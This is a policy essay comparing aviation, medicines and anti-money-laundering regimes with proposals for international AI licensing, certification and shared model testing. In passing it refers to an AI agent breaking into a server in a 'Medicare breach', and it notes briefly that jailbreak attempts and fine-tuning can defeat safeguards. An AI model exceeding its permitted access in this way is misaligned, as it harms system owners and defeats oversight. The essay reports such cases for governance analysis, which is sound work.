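ICAO audits states' oversight of aviation safety and scores each state by the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. The global average was about 69% at the end of 2024, up from 62% ten years earlier, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. By then ICAO had audited 187 states. They did better at passing aviation laws (78%) and issuing licences (74%) than at supervising licence holders afterwards (63%) or resolving the safety problems they found (57%). About 45% of states could not ensure that they would attract and keep enough qualified staff, partly because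 industry pays more. A new AI regulator would have to compete for staff with some of the highest-paying employers in the world.

The audits also show that only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for meeting their duty to notify differences from the standards. A country may therefore accept a foreign certificate without knowing that the issuer departs from the standard. ICAO associates the audits with a long fall in fatal accidents, but it acknowledges that technology and other safety measures contributed too.

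ICAO can warn its members about a serious failing, but it cannot ground an airline and leaves any action to them. After its auditors found serious problems in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines.

The American programme assesses foreign regulators and limits the airlines of countries that fail. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team usually spends a week with the regulator and checks it against ICAO's standards, not American ones. The team looks at the same eight elements of oversight as ICAO, but a country either passes or fails, and failing one element puts it in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any. American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights as their own, a practice called codesharing.

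The FAA judges a country's regulator rather than its individual airlines, so even a careful airline suffers when its government regulates poorly. This gives a powerful domestic industry a reason to demand a better regulator.

### Mexico's downgrade, 2021 to 2023

Mexico shows how that pressure works. The FAA reassessed the country's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021, found that it fell short of ICAO's minimum standards in several areas, and downgraded Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021 (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021)). The FAA did not publish the details (Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation*). Mexico Business News' *Mexican Aviation Stuck in Category 2* reports that the United States wanted more inspectors for certain types of aircraft, updated training and a change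 to the aviation law.

After the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Delta had to remove its flight code from Aeromexico's flights, though Aeromexico could keep its own code on Delta's (AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021)). Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in the first half of 2023, according to calculations in Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). Traffic was also recovering from the pandemic, so the downgrade may not account for the whole decline. The head of Mexico's airline chamber estimated the damage at a billion dollars, according to Aviacionline's *Mexico regains FAA Category 1 status*, but the chamber had an interest in a large figure.

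Fixing the problems took longer than the first list suggested. After a review in mid-2022, Mexico's transport ministry said the FAA considered the original faults fixed but had new concerns about legislation, money and staff (Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*). In April 2023 the lower house of Congress passed amendments to the aviation and airport laws with 470 votes in favour and one abstention. Forbes' *Diputados aprueban reforma en aviación; buscan recuperación de categoría 1 de seguridad* (2023) reports that the aim was to regain the top rating. The government published the amendments on 3 May in the Diario Oficial's *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2023). American experts visited several times to help, and the FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico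 to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)).

The FAA had got Mexico to rewrite its law without a vote by any treaty body. It could do so because Mexican airlines badly wanted American routes. Russia was also in Category 2, but the rating puts little pressure on it because its airlines cannot fly to the United States anyway. A small country that gave the FAA a failing grade would probably hurt its own travellers more than it hurt American airlines.

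### The Boeing 737 MAX

The American regulator also had failings. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had approved the MAX in 2017 as a modification of the 737, a design from the 1960s, and had left much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Other regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval.

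By custom, aviation regulators follow the lead of the regulator in the country where an aircraft was designed. The day after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA still considered the aircraft airworthy, but other regulators grounded it before the FAA did.

| Regulator | Stopped flights | Cleared the aircraft to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 (passenger flights from January 2023) |
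| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Article 9 of the Chicago Convention lets a state immediately restrict flights over its territory in the interest of public safety, provided it treats all nationalities alike.

A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, to assess it properly. In December 2020 Congress tightened supervision of manufacturers' employees who carry out checks for the FAA, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The European regulator carried out its own review and test flights before it let the plane fly again, and set some conditions that the FAA had not.

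The agreement between the EU and the United States survived, but the Europeans now rely on it less. Their regulator said in 2021 that it would examine more of each new American design itself, and it did so with Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X. Recognition had broken down within three days, and regulators went back to duplicating some of the work it was meant to save.

European regulators trusted the FAA, which trusted Boeing, so several approvals rested on one company's account of its own software. AI licensing could fail in the same way. If an AI safety institute relied mainly on a developer's tests, a foreign government that recognised the institute's verdict would in effect be trusting the developer.

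### Medicines: one file, many decisions

Drug regulators have been more reluctant to trust one another, and one reason is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Many countries allowed its sale around 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept it off the American market because she was not satisfied with the evidence. She could not have done so if the United States had been obliged to recognise West Germany's approval.

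Each medicines agency made its own decisions and required its own paperwork, so companies had to rearrange the same results for each agency and sometimes repeat experiments. In 1990 regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to reduce this duplication. China's regulator joined in 2017. Experts from agencies and companies draft each guideline together and publish it for comment. The regulators then adopt it and apply it under their own laws.

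An early agreement shortened the longest routine toxicity study in rodents from twelve months to six. In 2000 the members agreed on the Common Technical Document, the standard file for a new medicine.

| Module | Contents | Same for every agency? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms, proposed label and other local papers | No |
| 2 | Summaries of the evidence | Yes |
| 3 | How the company makes the drug and controls its quality | Yes |
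| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Yes |
| 5 | Trials in people | Yes |

A drug agency can still ask for more data. Under a 1998 guideline, it may require a "bridging" study if it doubts that results from foreign patients apply to its own population, as Japan often did. Agencies can also read the same evidence differently. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, but the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it. But when staff from the two agencies compared 107 applications from 2014 to 2016, they found that the final decisions agreed more than 90% of the time.

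It is much less clear that the common file made approvals faster. American review times fell from more than two years to about one year during the 1990s, before the file existed, mainly because a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire reviewers and commit to deadlines. Japan had used the file since 2003, but the median time for an ordinary new drug was still 22 months in 2008. It fell below 12 months by 2011 as the agency hired more staff. Agencies that receive nearly the same file also still work at different speeds. Downing, Zhang and Ross (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2017) found a median review time of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European agency.

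The file probably saves companies time before they apply, since they can send their evidence to several agencies at once. Nobody has a good comparison with what would have happened without it. For AI, this suggests that a shared test report would save developers work but do little to speed up a regulator that had too few people to read it.

Some regulators have since moved closer to recognition. The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of most drug factories. Since January 2024 Britain has offered a short review, 60 days in the simplest cases, for medicines that certain foreign agencies have already approved, but it can still refuse them. The EU has gone furthest. Its members tried from the 1970s to rely on each other's approvals, but national authorities raised so many objections that in 1995 the EU introduced a single licence, which the European Commission grants for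 all member states. The EU could do this because its members already shared laws and a court.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Both regimes rest on some agreement about what "safe" means. Aircraft engineers work to the standard that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to fly that many hours. Drug regulators compare patients who received a medicine with patients who did not, and count deaths, heart attacks or other outcomes chosen in advance.

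These measures can mislead. Boeing's safety analysis depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault within seconds. But regulators at least agreed on what Boeing had to show, which they could not yet do for a frontier model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes what an AI evaluation should measure as more contested than a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. Misuse adds a difficulty that mechanical wear does not, because people deliberately look for ways round the safety test. A criminal who wants a model's help with hacking will keep trying new prompts, so a failure rate from last month's tests may soon be out of date.

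Aviation has the same difficulty with AI in aircraft. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) concludes that traditional certification does not work for opaque, unpredictable systems, and that standards bodies have concentrated on less critical uses such as route planning. In July 2025, a working paper for the assembly of ICAO (2025) still asked the organisation to start on basic guidance for AI in safety-critical uses.

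Recognition is also easier when products change slowly. A new airliner takes years to certify and may stay in production for decades. A drug's active molecule stays the same after approval, and the maker needs permission for important changes in how it is made. By contrast, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks of releasing it, so even Britain's 60-day review would have finished after the product had changed.

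Exempting small updates from re-examination would be risky. On the MAX, regulators gave MCAS too little attention because it was a change to a familiar aircraft. With AI, it is also hard to tell in advance which changes are small, since a few training examples can undo a model's safeguards.

Finally, an importing country has to be able to refuse a product. A regulator can bar an aircraft from its country's airspace or keep a drug out of pharmacies. It can also order a company with local customers to withdraw an AI model, as the EU's law allows. It has much less control over a model whose weights anyone can download, or one that a foreign developer is still testing in-house, as in the Medicare breach.

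Refusing to accept a foreign licence can also leave a country without a product it depends on. When Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, its airlines had other Boeings and Airbuses to fly, but a country that has built its public services on one American AI model may have no good substitute. In aviation, the United States used access to its market to discipline Mexico's regulator. That kind of pressure would work less well on the United States and China, which most need outside scrutiny of their AI but depend least on other countries' markets.

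### The case for an "ICAO for AI"

Supporters of an ICAO for AI think aviation is a better model than nuclear energy. Regroup Playbook argues that governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. An ICAO for AI would copy the 1944 aviation bargain. All countries would work on common safety standards, leaving export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller groups. National regulators would apply the standards, so no government would have to hand its licensing power to a world body.

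Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, give two reasons why such a body might help. Common standards would save each national regulator from working out the necessary safety rules alone. And where states are tempted to undercut one another, somebody has to monitor whether they apply the standards, as ICAO does through its audits. United Nations University, which thinks a single global regulator is unlikely, wants countries to go on to recognise each other's certification of AI systems. Developers would keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored a model.

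Accident reporting may be the most promising practice to copy from aviation. Aviation investigators try to find out why an accident happened and leave it to others to assign blame. Pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, though this protection doesn't cover gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate AI incident reports from liability in the same way and set up independent investigators. It also describes the reporting system as the part of aviation most useful to AI governance. OpenAI might have told Australia about the Medicare breach sooner if it had less to fear from an early, incomplete report.

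Even for aircraft, ICAO's audits found that only 44% of states had an independent accident investigation authority, and only 41% had measures to keep safety investigations separate from judicial ones. Protecting people who report also matters less if nothing forces them to report. An airline cannot hide a crash, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows that its agent broke into a server.

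The 1944 agreement on aviation would be harder to repeat for AI because safety and commerce overlap more, a problem that Regroup Playbook underrates. Delegates in 1944 could separate the two because a standard for radio signals did not affect who got the route from London to New York. Export controls on chips can be used against commercial rivals, but they are also one of the few ways to limit who can train a dangerous model, so an international body that left them out would have no say over one of the strongest safety tools available. An AI convention could exclude military systems, as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, but armed forces can use the same underlying model that a company sells to the public.

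Governments also had a practical motive, because an airline cannot run an international service unless the countries at both ends agree on procedures. Common rules would benefit AI developers, mainly by lowering compliance costs, but a chatbot can operate abroad without any such agreement.

ICAO is under strain. In September 2026 its legal director, Michael Gill, said that geopolitical disputes increasingly take its governing bodies' time away from work on common standards (CAPA's *ICAO director of legal affairs* (2026)). A month later the organisation called states' enforcement of the basic rules of flying "inconsistent" (CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026)). Aviation has still stayed very safe, partly because airlines and manufacturers lose customers when aircraft crash. AI developers have a weaker commercial incentive to prevent harm,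 because much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people who never bought it.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the aviation and shipping organisations but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate" existing institutions. Hatz finds the same view in much of the literature, where several proposals combine functions from ICAO, the IAEA and scientific bodies. ICAO's standards and audits would suit such a combination, but its members wrote the standards decades before they agreed to the audits. The United States was also restricting airlines from countries with poor safety oversight before the compulsory audits began. The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would instead combine standards, checks on governments and trade restrictions from the start.

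## A proposal to certify countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes governing frontier AI through an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would check whether each country regulates its AI companies properly. Countries that passed would restrict trade in AI with those that failed. The United States used the same kind of pressure to get Mexico to rewrite its aviation law, by limiting what Mexican airlines could do in the American market. The paper's twelve authors came from universities, research institutes and Microsoft. No government has founded such a body, but the design is detailed enough to test.

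### From standards to trade bans

The scheme starts with minimum standards, which the IAIO would write with national regulators. These standards would cover only risks that enough states agree on, such as threats to public safety. Countries could keep different rules on privacy, for example.

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which every country would have to require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one licence for itself and another for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to send the regulator its plans before training. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to account for their chips and report customers who train frontier models. The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth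 of California's, and regulators would adjust it as training methods improve. The EU, the United States, China and South Korea do not require permission to train a model, so the IAIO could not certify any of them under this standard today.

The IAIO would then certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. It would assess whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them.

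Certified countries would enforce the certificates through their own trade laws. They would bar imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips, models and other AI inputs to those countries, and try to prevent buyers from shopping around for a willing seller, as export-control groups for weapons technology do.

In the basic version of the scheme, each certified country decides whether to adopt these bans. In the stronger version, a country must write them into its law before the IAIO will certify it. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort that each government would rather leave to another. Under the stronger version, the punishment is automatic, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*,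 keeps both versions and considers it an advantage that the scheme does not require a treaty.

Trager and colleagues leave open who would run the IAIO. They are unsure about a UN agency like ICAO, because the permanent members of the Security Council have different interests in AI. The alternatives are a private non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, or a partnership of governments, companies and charities like Gavi. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, much as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

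### Why certify states, and why leave out the military

The main reason for certifying states is to protect secrets. A thorough test of a frontier model may require access to its internal workings and training methods, and an international inspector could pass that information to a rival country. If American officials examine American companies and Chinese officials examine Chinese ones, the IAIO only needs to check how well those officials do their job. National regulators can also punish a company quickly, whereas the IAEA has to refer violations to the Security Council.

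This protection makes the IAIO dependent on what regulators tell it. European regulators were in a similar position when they relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the IAIO to set standards. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation. A model that used to need 5×10²⁴ FLOP now needs 5×10²³ and no longer requires a licence. The IAIO should lower its threshold, but it may not know this unless the developer's government tells it, and telling it could alert rivals. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, where only a few staff see intelligence from member states, under confidentiality agreements. A government could also recommend a new threshold without explaining it, but China would have good reason to suspect that an unexplained American threshold favoured American companies. Trager and colleagues accept that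 governments will still withhold some information.

The scheme excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues wanted to start with civilian AI because companies led the field. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. They also chose it because governments were already discussing civilian rules, while arms control is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues expect civilian rules to influence the military eventually, since armed forces rely on civilian technology and suppliers.

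The exclusion leaves a large gap. A government could keep a project out of the licensing system by putting it under military control, with the same staff and chips, and the IAIO would have no right to ask about it.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The proposal draws on aviation, shipping and finance for evidence that certifying governments can change their behaviour. The financial example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering and which now also deals with the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, although it cannot fine a country or close a bank.

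FATF checks countries through mutual evaluation, in which officials from some members assess another. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the steps. At least six months before the visit, FATF's staff and the country agree on a timetable. About five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, study the country's laws and data and then spend around ten working days there. They judge whether the laws meet the standards and whether they work in practice. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members meet to discuss the report and decide its final wording. The process takes a year or more, during which an AI developer might release several models. An IAIO that worked at this speed could judge a regulator's general competence, but it would miss a sudden decline.

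FATF publishes two lists, which it updates in February, June and October. The grey list covers countries that have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them by a deadline. The black list covers the most dangerous cases, which at the end of October 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. In June 2026 members took Algeria and Namibia off the grey list and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina (FATF, 2026). A country gets off the list by completing an action plan and passing another visit.

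The lists have no legal force of their own, though FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from American law, and that grey-listing does not require extra checks on every customer connected with a listed country. But banks use the grey list to judge risk, and some would rather drop customers in a listed country than pay for more checks.

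### What a listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated the damage using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, mostly emerging or developing economies. FATF had grey-listed 28 of the 81. A listed country may also have a poor credit rating or a weak currency, which would put off investors anyway. To allow for this, they started with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to predict capital flows and again to predict grey-listing, kept the variables selected in either round, and then estimated the effect of the listing itself.

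Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%) from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it. The estimate was 4.8% with a window of one quarter on each side and 8.2% with a window of four. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, 7.6% is a loss of $1.9 billion a quarter.

This estimate may be too high. Only about 0.7% of the observations came from grey-listing episodes, and several earlier studies had found small effects or none. Using data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, Lagarda and Verastegui estimated that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. They also looked for a sudden break when FATF published its decision, which gradual changes in the economy would not easily explain, and found a drop of 1.2 to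 1.4 percentage points. That figure excludes anything investors did earlier because they expected a bad result. When countries came off the list, only 40% to 70% of the effect reversed.

Even the lower estimate is enough to worry a finance minister, so FATF probably puts real pressure on many governments. It is harder to tell whether this reduces crime. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that some money may move to informal channels, where authorities see less of it. Similarly, countries could pass the laws needed for an IAIO certificate without anyone being able to show that their models had become safer.

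### The game with an import ban

In the earlier two-state game, a strict state could deter its neighbour from being lax if a ban on the neighbour's products would lower the neighbour's payoff by more than 1. Suppose the ban lowers it by 2. As before, the first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
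| **A is lax** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both states are strict, neither gains by becoming lax (its payoff would fall from 3 to 2), and if both are lax, neither gains by becoming strict alone (its payoff would fall from 2 to 1). The ban can therefore sustain an agreement, but it gives neither state a reason to become strict first.

With many states, the result depends on how much of the market the certified ones control. Call that share s, and assume for simplicity that the payoffs change in proportion to it. A strict state gets 1 if no other state is strict and 3 if all are, so its payoff is 1 + 2s. A lax state would get 2 + 2s without a ban. The ban takes away 2s, which leaves it with 2. Being strict is better when:

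1 + 2s > 2, which means s > 1/2

If certified states control 60% of the market, an outsider gains by joining, because its payoff is 2.2 instead of 2. If they control 40%, a member would do better to leave, since its payoff from staying is 1.8. If a full ban lowers a lax state's payoff by p instead of 2, the tipping point is a market share of 1/p, so a harsher ban allows a smaller group to succeed.

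The scheme therefore needs several large markets to commit together at the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with "just a few major players" whose trade rules would draw in the rest. The report also warns that if a few key markets left, they could start a cascade of departures. In the model, if a country with 15% of the market left a group with 60%, the remaining members would control 45%, and each would do better by leaving too.

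Some evidence suggests that trade penalties help agreements succeed. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But the model assumes that a ban costs nothing to the states that impose it, which is a poor assumption for countries that import most of their AI.

### Can anyone trace AI in a supply chain?

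The import ban is easiest to apply to a model that a foreign company sells directly over the internet, because the customer knows who the seller is. It is also fairly practical for a product that contains a model, such as a car with a voice assistant, because the manufacturer can show the contract under which it got the model.

But Trager and colleagues want the standard to cover any AI involved in developing a product. If an engineer in an uncertified country used a local model to write a washing machine's control software, the finished code might show no sign of this, and a customs officer could not find out by inspecting the machine.

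Their answer draws on forestry, where auditors follow certified wood from one company to the next. They also point to ways of marking digital files to show their origin. These methods work best when sellers want to prove a product's origin, as sellers of certified wood do because the wood fetches a higher price. A manufacturer that had used forbidden AI would want to hide that and could leave the marks out. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say controls would have to develop further.

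A realistic ban would probably cover AI services and products that contain a model, and rely on manufacturers' declarations for the rest. Countries would then lose less by staying outside, so the first group of certified countries would have to be larger.

### Would trade law allow the ban?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate between one another's products, but a government can restrict trade when this is necessary to protect life or health, or when it considers the restriction necessary for its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law applies to AI, and think the IAIO's bans could qualify for these exceptions. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

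If a country defended a ban as necessary for safety, WTO judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect the ban to pass this test if it effectively reduces risk. That condition is harder to meet when nobody can trace the AI in a product.

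A case about shrimp suggests another difficulty. The United States barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled that the United States had applied the law unfairly, partly because it demanded essentially the same rules as its own, and partly because it turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat's home country had no certificate. The IAIO's ban would similarly shut out a careful developer in a badly regulated country. But the United States made its scheme more flexible and won when Malaysia challenged it again in 2001, so certifying countries is not unlawful in itself. The IAIO's ban would be easier to defend legally if it accepted different laws that worked equally well and let careful companies qualify separately, though this exemption would weaken the pressure on their governments.

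A country that banned American AI may have more to fear from retaliatory tariffs, like those Trump threatened over digital rules, than from losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its members, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved.

### Decertifying the United States or China

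FATF has listed some sizeable economies. South Africa, one of its own members, left the grey list in October 2025 along with Nigeria, according to New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). FATF has been more cautious with great powers. Russia's membership was still suspended in June 2026, but FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) does not include Russia, and neither does the black list. FATF normally decides by consensus, and some of its members trade heavily with Russia. The United States is on neither list. FATF adopted a new evaluation of it in October and is due to publish it in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

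Decertifying the United States would be much harder than listing South Africa. Other countries would have to ban the AI products that their companies and public services use every day. They also could not threaten to cut off its supply of chips, because American companies design most of the advanced ones. The ban might hurt the certified states more than the United States.

China depends less on selling AI to the West, and the United States already restricts its access to chips. Trager and colleagues treat certification as a necessary condition for receiving exports, but probably not a sufficient one, so China could meet every standard and still not get the chips. To make joining worthwhile, the United States would have to promise to ease its controls somewhat if China were certified.

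Reserved board seats would make membership more attractive to both countries, but would also give each a say over its own certificate. Trager and colleagues also consider a smaller club of allies that would set stricter standards alongside the global ones. The club would be quicker to set up and its members could share more secrets, but it would have less legitimacy elsewhere and would not cover Chinese developers if China stayed out.

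### The cost to poor countries

Trager and colleagues expect poor countries to be able to join cheaply. A government that could not afford a specialised regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, though it would impose any penalties itself. The IAIO would also train officials and help draft rules. One inspection team could serve many countries, saving each the cost of building and protecting its own.

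This is a sensible answer to the shortage of experts, and most poor countries have few companies or data centres large enough to need a licence. But the IAIO would then certify countries partly on the basis of its own monitoring. Trager and colleagues would give monitoring and certification to separate parts of the organisation, which would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. A certified country might also have to stop importing cheap AI from an uncertified one.

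FATF's record gives more reason for concern. Its June 2026 grey list included Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in capital inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. The Tribune reports that FATF's evaluators rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness. These countries have had years of guidance and pressure, so help with drafting laws was evidently not enough. In October FATF agreed to introduce assessments tailored to countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). The IAIO could start with similar assessments and give poor countries longer to comply before any trade ban took effect.

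### Models that anyone can download

The scheme is weakest against open-weight models. If a developer in an uncertified country publishes a model's weights, people in certified countries can download them for free, with no shipment for border officials to stop. The data-centre licence would not affect most of these users either, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and they would need far fewer than 1,000 chips.

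Trager and colleagues want regulators involved before training begins because a model is difficult to contain once it exists. In a certified country, the regulator could make a developer's licence depend on how it shares its models. In an uncertified one, the chip ban is supposed to stop developers from training dangerous models at all. The ban would take time to work, because it would not remove the chips a country already has, and it would be less effective if the country could make its own.

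The import ban would still affect established companies. A software firm in a certified country could not openly build an uncertified model into its product, because a competitor or former employee might report it. But a criminal using the model for a cyberattack would have no product to certify and could keep using his copy.

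## Common tests and standards: the network of AI safety institutes and the Paris declaration

An International AI Organization could judge a country's regulator only if governments agreed on how to test models. Since 2023 they have worked on this through summits, a network of government institutes and technical standards bodies, none of which can order a developer or a state to do anything.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

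Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its commitments. California has since turned part of these commitments into law by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

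Governments and companies had agreed that a third summit, in Paris in February 2025, would set common risk thresholds, according to TVC News. The summit set no such thresholds, but 61 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI (Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*). The United States and Britain did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, while a British spokesperson said the text was too vague about global governance and national security.

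At the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for "sovereign AI", which would make countries like France and India less dependent on the big technology companies (News' *France, India must shape AI rules together, says Macron* (2026)). He also mentioned safeguards, but the thresholds promised in Seoul still did not exist.

### The network and its new name

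The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has lasted better than the thresholds. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. In its mission statement, the network promised to promote "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". Members can run tests together and publish advice, but the network has no right to demand access to a model, and its advice is not binding.

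In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places it in a wider trend. Britain's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" that February, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The National (2026) reports that a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, partly to fit President Trump's AI action plan. Removing the word from the network's name probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

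The narrower purpose could still help with licensing, since countries can use the same tests without making licensing decisions jointly. In July 2026, twenty months after its first meeting, the network finished its first guide to good practice, for independent evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, keeping logs and "capability elicitation", which means trying different prompts and tools to find the most a model can do.

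### One model, three scores

To accept another country's test result, a country needs some confidence that its own institute would have found the same. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested this in its first joint exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 asks questions about a text, including some the text cannot answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores.

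| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Maths, after the institutes checked their code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading (F1 score, which combines precision and recall) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

In the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. To find out why their scores differed, they exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. Their software had extracted the model's answers in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose by more than six points. The British and American results still differed by 1.6 points, slightly more than their stated margins of error would cover.

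The institutes could not debug the reading scores in the same way because they had deliberately used different prompts. Britain and Singapore gave basic instructions, while the American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. The American score was almost ten points higher than Britain's. The three institutes had put different amounts of effort into getting the model to do well, and none had made a mistake.

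That is a serious problem for mutual recognition. Suppose countries agree to require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 on a test of hacking ability, and their institutes' scores differ as they did on the reading test. The American institute would require the safeguards, and the other two would not. A government that wanted to attract developers could even accept the common test and tell its institute not to try hard. The model would look safer, and the institute would have broken no rule. A common test therefore has to specify both the questions and how much effort the tester must make.

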